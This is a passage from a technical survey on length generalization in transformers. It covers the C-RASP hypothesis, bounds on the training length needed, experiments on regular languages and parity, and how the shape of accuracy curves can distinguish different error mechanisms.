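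Researchers often use a stronger claim than the theorem. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), call it the C-RASP hypothesis: transformers length-generalize on a task if and only if a C-RASP program can solve it. The "if" part extends the theorem to real training, and no proof covers the "only if" part. The support comes from experiments, in which transformers have mostly succeeded on longer strings when such a program exists and failed when none does.

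### How long the training strings must be

The theorem guarantees that a sufficient training length $N_0$ exists but doesn't give its size. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study how large it must be for an ideal learner that sees every string up to some length and returns the simplest rule that fits. The learner needs the shortest length such that any two different rules within a given complexity limit disagree on some string up to that length. With only shorter strings, no learner can always succeed, because two rules would fit the same data and either could be the right one.

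Strings of length up to $2c-2$ are enough to identify a finite automaton with up to $c$ states. Parity has two states, so this learner can identify it from strings of at most two symbols. Transformers trained on parity strings of up to 40 symbols fail on longer ones. The results differ because parity is simple when measured by automaton size but has no C-RASP program.

Chen and colleagues also give bounds for parts of C-RASP. A program with one level of counting might check whether more than 8/9 of the symbols are 1s. Telling it apart from a program with a threshold of 9/10 requires a string of at least ten symbols, since no shorter string has a proportion above 8/9 but not above 9/10. If the constants in such programs are no larger than $T$, a length of order $T^2$ is enough to distinguish them. For a restricted set of two-level programs that make $K$ such comparisons at every position,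 the bound rises to $T^{O(K)}$, a power of $T$ whose exponent is at most proportional to $K$.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, work directly with Limit Transformers. Suppose two models nearly agree on all short strings. For any long string, Izzo and colleagues construct a short one on which each model gives nearly the same output as on the long one. The models must then nearly agree on the long string too. For a head that averages over all tokens, a string of ten symbols with three a's can stand in for a string of 1,000 symbols with 300. Their bound for one layer is of the order of the larger of these two numbers:

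$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta^7 \left(\frac{\tau L\, |\Sigma|^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the precision in bits, $\gamma$ the smallest gap between different attention scores, $L$ a measure of the size of the weights, $|\Sigma|$ the number of symbols in the alphabet and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. As before, $\Delta$ is the period and $\tau$ the reach of the position scores. With 16 bits and a gap of one half, the first number is about 4.3 billion. In the proof, attention must be completely sharp by this length, but it can become so much earlier.

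Izzo and colleagues tested the general trend by training one-layer transformers to output

$$\sin\left(\omega\,\frac{n_0 - n_1}{n_0 + n_1}\right)$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of 0s and 1s. As the test strings grew, the error levelled off. It settled at a lower value after training on longer strings and at a higher one when $\omega$ was larger, which requires larger weights. Two-layer models that predicted the next symbol from earlier occurrences of the same context followed a similar pattern.

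However, a small error at every length is a weaker guarantee than an exact algorithm. The signal from one unclosed bracket shrinks as strings get longer, so a fixed error $\varepsilon$ can exceed it.

### When no bound can exist

C-RASP as a whole has no computable bound, which Yang and colleagues prove by turning equations into strings. To represent $3 \times 2 = 6$, they write

$$xxx\;\; zzz\,y\,ZZZ\,Y\;\; zzz\,y\,ZZZ\,Y$$

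There are three $x$'s, two $y$'s and six $z$'s. The capital letters only help with the checking. A C-RASP program can verify the multiplication by comparing counts. At every $y$, the number of $z$'s minus the number of $Z$'s must equal the number of $x$'s, and at every $Y$ there must be as many $z$'s as $Z$'s. Further comparisons check the order of the letters.

Yang and colleagues can join such strings together to build, for any polynomial equation, a program that accepts exactly the strings encoding its whole-number solutions, and so accepts nothing if there are none. Suppose we could compute a length such that, if this program differs at all from one that always rejects, it does so on some string no longer than that. Checking every string up to that length would then settle whether the equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can settle this for all such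 equations, so no such length is computable.

The programs in this proof have only two levels of counting. This doesn't contradict the two-level bound of Chen and colleagues, which applies to restricted programs that cannot use fixed constants in comparisons such as "the depth is at most 4". It doesn't contradict the two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues either, because that bound covers only networks whose outputs change gradually, while the output of a C-RASP comparison changes abruptly.

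A computable bound on the training length needed for generalization does exist for C-RASP₊, a fragment whose programs can add counts and compare them with constants but cannot subtract one count from another. Yang and colleagues show that these programs recognize the same languages as transformers that round to a fixed precision even inside attention. The sufficient length is exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough. For example, a program that checks for at least a million a's can store that constant in 20 bits, but it can't be distinguished from a program that always rejects using strings of fewer than a million symbols.

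| Rule assumed to be | Length that suffices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A finite automaton with $c$ states | $2c-2$ | Chen and colleagues |
| A one-level threshold with constants up to $T$ | Order $T^2$ | Chen and colleagues |
| A restricted two-level program with $K$ comparisons | $T^{O(K)}$ | Chen and colleagues |
| A C-RASP₊ program | Exponential in program size | Yang and colleagues |
| Any C-RASP program | No computable bound | Yang and colleagues |

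Even where the sufficient length is exponential, the strings that separate two programs can be simple. Zetzsche and colleagues abbreviate repeated blocks, so a million a's becomes the letter a with the number 1,000,000. They prove that if two C-RASP₊ programs differ, they differ on some string whose abbreviated form is only polynomially long in the size of the programs. The same holds for C-RASP programs with one level of counting. The full strings may still be enormous, but the result lowers the bound on how many training strings suffice from an exponential of an exponential in program size to a single exponential.

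With random training strings, their number and their length both matter. Henry and colleagues study this for fixed-precision transformers without positional encoding. For $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols, they bound the error at any greater length by

$$\text{error} \le \frac{B}{N \cdot a(K)}$$

where $B$ depends mainly on the size of the networks. The term $a(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ trials, each with probability $1/|\Sigma|$. Here $C$ is the length at which complete agreement between two such networks guarantees agreement everywhere. If $C$ is 15 and there are two symbols, $a(15)$ is 1 in 32,768, while $a(30)$ is about 0.57. By this bound, doubling the length of the strings reduces the number needed by a factor of almost 19,000. Below length $C$ there is no guarantee for any number of strings.

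### What a finite test can settle

If the experimenter knew that a network behaved like an automaton with at most 251 states, testing it on every string up to length 500 would identify that automaton. No similar calculation gives a sufficient test length for a network that can compare unlimited counts.

The unknown $N_0$ also makes the theorem hard to test. If a transformer trained up to length 50 fails at length 100 on a task that has a C-RASP program, the training strings may have been too short. If it succeeds on a task without one, that doesn't contradict the theorem either, because the theorem rules out success only at sufficiently greater lengths.

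Zetzsche and colleagues discuss a case where the C-RASP hypothesis seems to make the wrong prediction. They limit parity to strings with at most $2k$ a's, still requiring an even number. A C-RASP program can recognize these strings by checking whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to $2k$, so the hypothesis predicts success, but transformers fail even for moderate limits. In a test that stops at 150 symbols, parity is the same task as its limited version with $k = 75$, so the lack of a C-RASP program for unlimited parity can't fully explain failure there.

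Their answer is that program size matters. The program for limited parity grows in proportion to $k$, so by their bound it might take exponentially many training strings to learn. The program that checks for more than $k$ a's only has to store the constant $k$, which takes about $\log_2 k$ bits, so the bound is polynomial in $k$. This restores the original conjecture's requirement that the program be short. The explanation is still partial, because an upper bound on the number of training strings doesn't show that a learner needs that many.

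When testing every long string is impossible, the result on abbreviated strings suggests including strings with long repeated blocks. For example, the string of 21 opening brackets followed by 21 closing ones has a very short abbreviated form, and it exposes the counter capped at 20. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such strings are enough for brackets, because the bracket program has two levels and uses subtraction or its equivalent. But they can catch errors of this kind that random strings rarely reveal.

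## Testing the predictions on regular languages and parity

Regular languages are a good test of the C-RASP hypothesis because their automata are small enough that one can prove whether a C-RASP program exists. Huang and colleagues tested it on 17 regular languages that Bhattamishra and colleagues had assembled in 2020. LSTMs do well on all of them, but transformers succeed on only some, and no earlier theory explained which.

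### Seventeen languages and three predictors

Huang and colleagues trained causal transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The table also shows two older measures of difficulty. A language is star-free if an automaton can recognize it without counting modulo some number. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length.

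| Languages | C-RASP program | Star-free | AC⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine languages, including brackets nested at most 2, 3, 4 and 12 deep | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No three 0s in a row | With local position tests | Yes | Yes |
| $(aa)^*$, $(aaaa)^*$ and $(abab)^*$ | With periodic position tests | No | Yes |
| The last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | None | Yes | Yes |
| No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | None | No | Yes |
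| Even length and an even number of 1s | None | No | No |
| Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | None | No | No |

Transformers with learned absolute encodings (APE) generalized on the 13 languages with a program and failed on the other four. Star-freeness would have predicted the results correctly for all but four of the 17 languages: the three that need periodic tests and the one that depends on the last symbol that isn't 2.

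Membership in AC⁰ correctly predicts the result for 15 of these languages, which is not much worse than C-RASP. It does far worse on the eight algorithmic tasks in the same paper, where it is right about only three and C-RASP is right about all eight. Three of its five errors are on versions of majority, the task of finding the most frequent symbol, which lie outside AC⁰ even though transformers generalize on them. The other two are on addition and copying arbitrary strings, which lie inside AC⁰ even though transformers fail on them.

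Huang and colleagues also considered dot-depth, which grades star-free languages by how many levels of concatenation their definitions need. A one-layer transformer with APE generalized on brackets nested up to 12 deep, which have dot-depth 12, but a six-layer transformer with the same width and number of heads failed on the last-symbol language, which has dot-depth 2.

The seventeen correct predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because several of the languages are similar. Four are bracket languages that differ only in maximum depth, and three are close relatives of $(aa)^*$. Bhattamishra and colleagues had also published length generalization results for these languages four years earlier, so C-RASP partly explained a known pattern.

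### Why even-length strings need positions

The language $(aa)^*$ contains the strings of a's with even length. A C-RASP program can recognize it only with periodic position tests, so the theory predicts length generalization with APE but not with NoPE. The results matched this prediction.

In a NoPE model, the only information about length is the start token's share of the attention, which is $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ a's in an averaging head. The later layers must turn this shrinking number into an answer that alternates between even and odd. They could do so up to length 50 by dividing the range into 50 intervals, one for each length, but none of these would correspond to length 51.

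Every C-RASP program without position tests has this problem, which Huang and colleagues prove by induction on the levels of counting. Suppose that, beyond some length, each condition being counted stays true or stays false. Each count then either grows by one with every further a or stays the same. Comparing sums of such counts amounts to comparing two straight lines, which cross at most once, so the result of the comparison eventually stops changing too. A program has finitely many levels, so its final answer also stops changing.

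With APE, the model can compare the last token's position with the start token's. The number of a's is even exactly when both positions are even or both are odd. The last token's position alone isn't enough, because training shifts each string by a random offset.

The proof that parity has no program even with position tests also uses this result. For any program, there is a number $s$ that is a multiple of all its periods and larger than the reach of its local tests. The proof uses strings made by repeating a block of $s$ 0s, a 1 and $s-1$ more 0s. With $s = 4$, the 1s fall at positions 5, 13, 21 and so on. Every periodic test gives the same result at each 1, and no local test reaches from one 1 to the next. A program that computed parity on these strings would therefore have to recognize $(aa)^*$ without positions, which is impossible.

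### Two similar automata

Huang and colleagues needed a separate argument for each language. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), Yang and colleagues give a general decision procedure. They open with two star-free languages that show why such a procedure is useful. The strings in $(ab+bbaa)^*$ consist of blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and those in $(ab+aabb)^*$ consist of blocks ab and aabb. The automata look much alike, but transformers trained up to length 50 generalized to length 150 only on the $bbaa$ language.

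In the $bbaa$ language, the number of a's minus the number of b's returns to zero after every complete block. This balance is −1 after both b and bba, but the next symbol must be b after b and a after bba. A second count can tell the two cases apart if it goes up by one whenever a b brings the balance to −2 and down by one whenever an a brings it to 0.

| Read so far | Nothing | b | bb | bba | bbaa | bbaaa | bbaaab |
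|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second count also returns to zero after every block, so it stays reliable at any length.

In the $aabb$ language, the balance is 1 after both a and aab, but another a may follow only the first. The mirror image of the second count goes up when an a brings the balance to 2 and down when a b brings it to 0. This count returns to zero after aabb but drops by one after every ab. After a thousand ab blocks it is −1,000, and its value no longer shows how far into a block the string is.

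No other count works either. The block aabb is ab with another ab inserted in the middle, so if a count returns to zero after both kinds of block, the inserted ab must add zero to it. Since a and aab differ only by this ab, the count is the same after both.

### What the decision procedure checks

The procedure of Yang and colleagues carries out this kind of reasoning for any finite automaton:

1. Take a group of states in which the automaton can get from any state to any other.
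2. Find all ways of giving each symbol a whole-number weight so that the weights cancel around every loop in the group. The running total then depends only on the current state.
3. Separate the states that have different totals.
4. Repeat, letting a symbol's weight also depend on what the earlier totals reveal about the state.
5. Stop when a round separates nothing new.

The language has a C-RASP program without position tests exactly when this separates all the states in every group, including those one step outside it. The weights have to cancel because a string can go around a loop any number of times. If they don't, the total eventually passes every constant in the program, and comparisons that use it give the same answer from then on.

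Finding the weights means solving linear equations, and every round but the last separates at least two more states, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the automaton.

In the parity automaton, a 0 leaves the state unchanged, so its weight must be zero. Two 1s return the automaton to the same state, so the weight of a 1 must also be zero. Every total is then zero and cannot be used to distinguish the two states.

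### 125 languages up to length 500

Yang and colleagues had a general procedure, so they could test languages that nobody had picked for their known behaviour. They generated 100 of their 125 languages by sampling random regular expressions. For each language they drew 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, trained NoPE transformers on 80% of them to predict the automaton's state, and tested the models on strings of up to 500 symbols.

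In the best of the selected runs, accuracy on languages with a C-RASP program stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training range. On languages without one, it fell quickly, usually soon after length 50.

Training on more strings or longer ones did not remove the failures. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 100 generated languages with ten times as many strings and got the same split between success and failure. They also generated 50 more complex languages and trained on lengths up to 200. The models still failed on the languages without a program and succeeded on the rest.

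Every regular language with such a program is star-free, and every star-free regular language is in AC⁰. Star-freeness and membership in AC⁰ therefore both wrongly predict success on some languages where NoPE transformers fail, such as $(ab+aabb)^*$.

The results conflict with an earlier claim that transformers generalize only on a smaller class of languages. In 2025 Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell suggested that transformers consistently fail on languages whose automata can return to a state after leaving it, such as $(ab)^*$. Yang and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that have a C-RASP program but fall outside the smaller class. Li and Cotterell also trained their models to accept or reject whole strings, which provides much less information than a label at every step. The small sample seems a likely cause of the disagreement, but the training format could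 also matter, and the 125-language experiment does not test C-RASP in the accept-or-reject format.

### A transformer that computes parity exactly

Transformers can represent solutions to all 17 of the earlier languages, including the four on which they failed. For parity, researchers have written out the weights of a transformer that solves it.

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that if a transformer's attention scores stay within a fixed range, its confidence in its answer on parity must approach 50% as the input gets longer. Under this condition, each of $n$ tokens gets an attention weight of order $1/n$, so changing one symbol changes a head's output at any other position by at most order $1/n$. Later layers can magnify that change only by a fixed factor. But changing one symbol always reverses the parity, so the outputs for even and odd strings must get closer together as $n$ grows.

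Low confidence doesn't have to mean wrong answers. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer that gets parity right at every length. It has no causal mask, and it gives its answer at a special start token in position 0. If $k$ is the number of 1s and $n$ is the number of tokens, including the start token, it works like this:

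1. An averaging head computes $k/n$ at every position.
2. The positional encoding at position $i$ includes $i/n$. The feed-forward step compares this with $k/n$ and outputs $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

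For the string 01101, $k$ is 3, so the network marks position 3. The position is odd, so the string has an odd number of 1s.

When $n$ is even, the final signal is

$$s = \pm\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the second-layer heads prefer their positions. The network converts $s$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. With $c = 1$, it gives the correct answer for 01101 a probability of about 51.1%. For a string of 999 symbols, that probability is about 50.00004%. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and measured perfect accuracy on random strings of 1 to 1,000 symbols.

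They also restored the confidence with layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed size. If the last vector contains $s$ and $-s$, rescaling makes even a tiny $s$ large. Because this magnification is unbounded, Hahn's limit no longer applies. But implementations add a small constant to the divisor to keep it away from zero, so the confidence still declines as strings grow.

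The construction doesn't contradict the proof that parity has no C-RASP program. In C-RASP, the value at position $k$ depends only on the symbols up to $k$, so it can't depend on whether the whole string contains $k$ 1s. The total is available at the last position, but the value at position $k$ can't be retrieved from there, because local tests reach only a fixed distance back.

### Why training misses the solution

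Chiang and Cholak showed that a transformer can compute parity, but found that training did not produce one. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, argue that theories of what transformers can express will not explain this. Many such theories don't predict any difficulty with parity, which has a simple program in the original RASP language, for instance. Hahn's 2020 limit is too strict, because it also applies to reporting the first symbol of a string, which transformers learn well.

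The explanation starts from average sensitivity, which is the number of symbols in a string that would each reverse the answer if changed on its own, averaged over all strings of length $n$. At length 100, the average is 1 for reporting the first symbol, about 8 for deciding whether most symbols are 1s, and 100 for parity.

Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer needs large weights or strong magnification by layer normalization to compute a sensitive function:

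$$C \cdot \text{mean}(B^2) \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

Here $C$ grows with the size of the weights, $B$ measures the magnification through all the layers, and $H$ is the number of heads. As strings get longer, the right-hand side stays bounded for majority but grows roughly as the square root of $n/\log n$ for parity, where it is about 2.7 times as large at length 500 as at length 40.

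Strong magnification makes the network fragile. Hahn and Rofin measure this by moving all the weights, apart from the positional encodings, a small distance in a random direction and taking the mean squared change in the output. If the network answers +1 or −1, this change is at least

$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}$$

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. The bound holds for arbitrarily small moves, provided the strings are long enough. For parity it is close to 1, which is the change we would see if every answer of +1 or −1 became an uninformative 0. For majority the bound goes to zero.

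Weights that compute parity on long strings are therefore surrounded by weights that do not. Hahn and Rofin argue that this makes them hard to find in training and explains the poor length generalization. They also found that the region around a trained solution gets steeper for parity as the training strings get longer, but not for majority. The theorem describes how fragile a solution is once the network has it, but not the path that gradient descent takes. It is plausible that fragile solutions are hard to reach, but they have not proved it.

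Sensitivity can't replace C-RASP as a general predictor. For example, transformers fail on the language of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0, even though its average sensitivity stays low at every length because usually only the last few symbols of a random string affect the answer.

Later work has applied the idea to other kinds of task. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues studied functions with more than two possible outputs. They found that lower sensitivity correlates with greater robustness and flatter solutions, which fits the account but does not show causation. The same paper connects parity to the path-star task, in which a model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given target. The resemblance is only partial, because changing the target token changes the whole answer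 in the path-star task, whereas changing any symbol does so in parity.

### What a parity failure shows

If a transformer fails at parity on long strings, the failure shows at most that this training procedure, with these strings and this encoding, did not find weights that work at every length. The same architecture may still be able to compute parity with other weights.

Whether the model learned the training lengths also matters. When Huang and colleagues had models read a whole string and then give a single answer, a four-layer transformer with APE reached 100% on parity up to length 50 but failed on longer strings. With NoPE, none of the smaller models in their search reached 100% even at the training lengths, so Huang and colleagues used a 12-layer model. A model that never fits the short strings may have learned no useful rule. The four-layer model must have learned something that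 works up to length 50, which could be a heuristic, such as a table of answers for each possible number of 1s, or an imprecise implementation of a general rule. Neither the C-RASP proof nor the sensitivity theorem establishes which it learned.

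## What the shape of an accuracy curve can show

A network's accuracy at each length is the easiest evidence to collect for telling whether it uses a table of answers or executes a rule imprecisely. We can predict the shape of this accuracy curve for simple versions of the candidate mechanisms.

### Slips at a constant rate

Suppose a network follows the right rule but has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of a mistake at every symbol, regardless of position and of earlier mistakes. It gets a string of $n$ symbols right with probability

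$$A(n) = (1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the short proof and its two assumptions: failures are independent, and the final answer is right if and only if every step is right. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, accuracy is 90.5% at length 100 and 60.6% at length 500.

If a network has the same independent chance of error at each symbol, its accuracy falls from the first symbol on, with no abrupt change at the end of the training range. Doubling the length squares the accuracy, so a network that gets 99% of strings right at length 50 should get 98% right at length 100 and 90.4% at length 500. A collapse just after length 50 rules out a constant error rate without any curve fitting.

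A perfect test score doesn't rule out a small, constant chance of error at each symbol. If a network gets 1,000 out of 1,000 strings of length 500 right, its error rate could still be as high as six per million symbols (with 95% confidence). At that rate, it would fail on 45% of strings of length 100,000.

The second assumption often fails for formal languages. In parity, two slips cancel, so the final answer is right with probability $\frac{1}{2}\left(1+(1-2\varepsilon)^n\right)$, which levels off at 50%. In flip-flop, each new write erases any earlier mistake. If one symbol in ten is a write, a slip rate of 0.001 leaves accuracy at about 99% however long the string is. On Even Pairs, a network that compares only the first and last symbols has two chances to slip, so its accuracy at the same slip rate stays at 99.8%.

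*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025) makes a similar argument about language models. If only some tokens are decisive and their number grows more slowly than the text, accuracy falls more slowly than the formula predicts, and it stops falling if their number stops growing.

### Rules that run out

Now take a network that reverses a binary string by getting the first 40 output symbols right and guessing the rest. Its share of correct symbols is

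$$\frac{40 + \frac{1}{2}(n-40)}{n} \qquad (n > 40)$$

which is He and Wu's formula for their cyclic counters with $L = 40$. It gives 90% at length 50, 75% at length 80 and 55% at length 400. But the chance of getting the whole string right is already less than one in a thousand at length 50. The same failure is a long slope under one scoring rule and a cliff under the other.

Averaged over lengths 41 to 500, the formula gives 60.9%. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, the best LSTM scored 60.9% on Reverse String, and the best simple RNN scored 62.0%. Perhaps both networks kept roughly the last 40 symbols, which is all that training required. Other patterns of error could produce the same average, so this is a guess until someone checks the accuracy at each length.

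A capped counter has a less visible edge. With a cap of 20, accuracy on random balanced strings declines gradually around length 300.

The number of layers can also determine the length at which accuracy drops. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to track the order of a few objects through a series of rearrangements. Accuracy was perfect up to a cutoff near the training length and then dropped steeply. In one of the two algorithms they identified, each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements, so the group size doubles with every layer, and five layers would cover at most 32 rearrangements. If adding layers moved the cutoff but lengthening the training strings did not, that would be evidence for this algorithm.

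The other algorithm separately computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. Li and colleagues could therefore tell the two algorithms apart by comparing two accuracy curves from the same model, one for this parity and one for the full order, to see at what length each drops.

### Signals that fade

An averaging head that decides whether a string has more 1s than 0s receives the difference between their frequencies. If the 1s lead by a single symbol, the difference is $1/n$. Suppose the later layers read this value with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of a correct answer is then

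$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{n\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.002$, accuracy on these closest cases is almost perfect at length 100, about 99.4% at 200, 84% at 500 and 69% at 1,000. The curve is flat at first, then bends down and approaches chance. On random strings it would be higher, because few of them are so close.

Drift in a recurrent counter has a similar effect. If every step adds a random error with standard deviation 0.01 and the network rounds the count to the nearest whole number, the accumulated error grows with the square root of the length. Accuracy is nearly perfect at length 100, 97.5% at length 500 and 88.6% at length 1,000. A systematic drift, like the one in the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues examined, grows in proportion to length, so accuracy falls more abruptly.

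Accumulating numerical error can therefore produce two different accuracy curves. Accuracy falls from the start if small inaccuracies occasionally flip a discrete state, but if they add up in a continuous value, it stays unchanged until the total crosses a threshold.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) observed a fading signal directly in *Beyond the Training Horizon*. They trained looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly, on inputs of up to 12 tokens. In one design, the probability of the correct intermediate result peaked at 0.95 to 1.00 for steps within the training range and at 0.90 to 0.92 for the next two steps. The models seldom corrected their errors, so mistakes persisted and compounded. If the signal keeps weakening, the slip rate rises with every step and accuracy falls faster than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

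### One error rate under four scores

The table shows the accuracy that results from a slip rate of 0.001 under different scoring rules. The third column assumes that a slip affects only the symbol where it occurs, and the fourth assumes that every answer after the first slip has a 50% chance of being correct.

| Length | Every answer right (%) | Share of answers right, local slips (%) | Share of answers right, lasting slips (%) | Final parity answer right (%) |
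|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5 | 99.9 | 97.6 | 90.9 |
| 500 | 60.6 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 68.4 |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | 99.9 | 71.6 | 50.9 |

The same network can have per-symbol accuracy that stays at 99.9% and whole-string accuracy that falls to 13.5% as strings get longer. Anyone who compares a per-symbol curve from one paper with a whole-string curve from another could easily mistake this difference in metric for a difference in mechanism.

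If errors within a string are independent, whole-string accuracy at length $n$ equals per-symbol accuracy raised to the power $n$. If whole-string accuracy is higher than that, the errors cluster in a few strings.

A network that lacks the rule can still have a flat accuracy curve above chance. For example, a network that checks only the form of Cycle Navigation strings would stay near 93% accuracy on long strings, regardless of their exact length.

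### Published curves

Occasional slips could explain the slight decline with length that Delétang and colleagues attribute to accumulating numerical errors. The Stack-RNN's average accuracy of 96.1% on arithmetic with brackets is compatible with this. If a slip leaves the network guessing among five answers, one slip in about 5,400 symbols would produce that average, with accuracy falling from 99.4% at length 41 to 92.9% at length 500. However, a network that was perfect up to length 478 and guessed after that would also average 96.1%. A slight decline fits occasional slips better than sudden failure, though a continuous drift would fit too. Delétang and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against alternatives.

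On languages without a C-RASP program, the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' models usually collapsed soon after length 50. A constant error rate per symbol cannot explain this, because the selected models were perfect up to that length, so the squaring rule would allow only a small loss by length 100. The steep fall suggests that the models learned a rule that works only up to a certain length, or relied on a signal barely precise enough for the training lengths.

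Most of the attempts to fit a formula to such curves concern large language models. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave five models tasks such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, and counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right. Across 19 combinations of model and task, the data rejected the constant-rate formula every time. Accuracy stayed high and then fell faster than an exponential. They use the formula

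$$A(n) = \exp\!\left(-\beta_0\, n\, \alpha^{\,n-1}\right)$$

in which $\beta_0$ is the initial error rate and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rate grows with length. When $\alpha$ is 1, this is the constant-rate curve again.

They also tried three other formulas with two parameters each. A stretched exponential fitted best on 14 of the 19 curves, their own formula on three, and a logistic curve on two. The differences in fit among these formulas were small compared with how badly the constant-rate formula fitted. All four gave nearly the same length at which accuracy reaches one half, so the data show where accuracy falls and that it falls too steeply for a constant rate of slips, but not which formula is right.

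Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps are correlated, but the curve alone doesn't show this. Independent errors would produce the same curve if their rate were constant within each string but higher in longer strings. Comparing whole-string with per-symbol accuracy could help separate the two explanations.

Their experiment with splitting problems is more informative. If the error rate were constant, splitting a string in half would not improve accuracy, because the two halves together contain as many chances for error as the whole. On a task of multiplying strings of quantum operators, splitting the problem in two raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's half-accuracy length from about 80 to 136, and splitting it in three raised it to 155. The error rate must therefore depend on how much the model does at once.

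*LongProc* (2025) reaches a similar result by plotting the logarithm of accuracy against output length, so that a constant error rate appears as a straight line. One model's results followed the line on two tasks, but most results fell below it.

The constant-rate formula roughly holds in *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026), which replaced some layers of a language model with approximations. The loss of accuracy grew from 3% on answers of about 1,500 tokens to 41% on answers of about 16,000, which implies two to four derailments per 100,000 tokens. The two lengths come from different mathematics benchmarks, so more than length changed. But the derailment rate rose when the researchers replaced more layers and fell when they made the approximation finer. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the shape of the curve, because it comes from varying the suspected cause.

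### Checks that separate look-alikes

The table lists what simple versions of each mechanism predict for a network that gives an answer at every step.

| Mechanism | Log of whole-string accuracy | First error in each string | Effect of longer training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slips | Straight line | Equally likely at every step not yet failed | No necessary change |
| Table tied to positions | Flat, then a cliff | Soon after the last entry | Cliff moves to the new maximum |
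| Capped counter | Flat, then bends down | After the count passes the cap | Drop moves if the cap rises |
| Averaging head | Flat, then bends down | Where the decision is close | Drop moves as precision improves |
| Guessing | Steep straight line | Near the start | None |

Retraining with a different maximum length shows whether the training range determines where accuracy starts to fall. Yang and colleagues came close to this check when they raised the training limit from 50 to 200 for their second set of languages, and failures again began shortly after the limit. If a fixed limit on what the architecture can resolve caused the failures, we would not expect them to move with the training limit. The comparison is incomplete because the languages also changed. Using the same language at both limits would make it stronger.

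A drop that moves with training length does not prove that the network uses a table or a cap. An averaging head trained up to length 100 has to resolve differences half as large as one trained up to length 50, so its drop should move too. How far the drop moves may help distinguish these cases. The depth of random balanced strings grows with the square root of their length, so raising a cap on depth from 20 to 40 should make the drop occur at about 1,100 symbols, almost four times the previous length.

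The network's confidence also helps distinguish an averaging head from a capped counter. With an averaging head, the margin between right and wrong answers shrinks steadily long before the first error, but with a capped counter it doesn't. An extreme case is Chiang and Cholak's hand-built parity network, which is always right but has very low confidence.

Locating the first error in each string shows how the failure rate changes from step to step. This is especially simple for a causal transformer, because its output at position 100 cannot depend on whether the string ends at 101 or 500. One set of long strings is therefore enough to measure whole-string accuracy at every shorter length, provided that the beginnings of long strings resemble short strings.

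*seqBench* (2025) found that when language models read the whole problem before answering, their first wrong step tended to come earlier in longer solutions. Neither a constant error rate per step nor one that rises with the step number predicts this, because both give early steps the same error rate in short and long problems.

First errors can also expose a defect at a particular place. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had language models carry out the MD5 hash function through a long series of tool calls, and traced each failed run to a single initial error. One of these errors, a skip from 40 to 48, recurred at the same location in failed runs. An average over all runs would not have distinguished it from the random errors.

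### Curves that belong to no single network

Researchers often average accuracy over runs with different random initializations. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of transformers on addition with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit addition. At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. As model size increased, the average score rose fairly smoothly while the most common score jumped. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token, so exact-match scoring did not create them.

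Some averages that Delétang and colleagues reported in 2022 seem to hide a single failed run. For the simple RNN on parity, they give a mean of 95.5% over ten runs and a standard deviation of 14.2. With that mean, the spread can hardly be so large unless nine runs scored about 100% and one about 55%, so no run scored near the average. For the Stack-RNN on Reverse String, the mean of 96.2% and standard deviation of 12.1 imply nine perfect runs and one at about 62%. An RNN without a stack also scores about 62%, so the tenth run probably never learned to use its stack.

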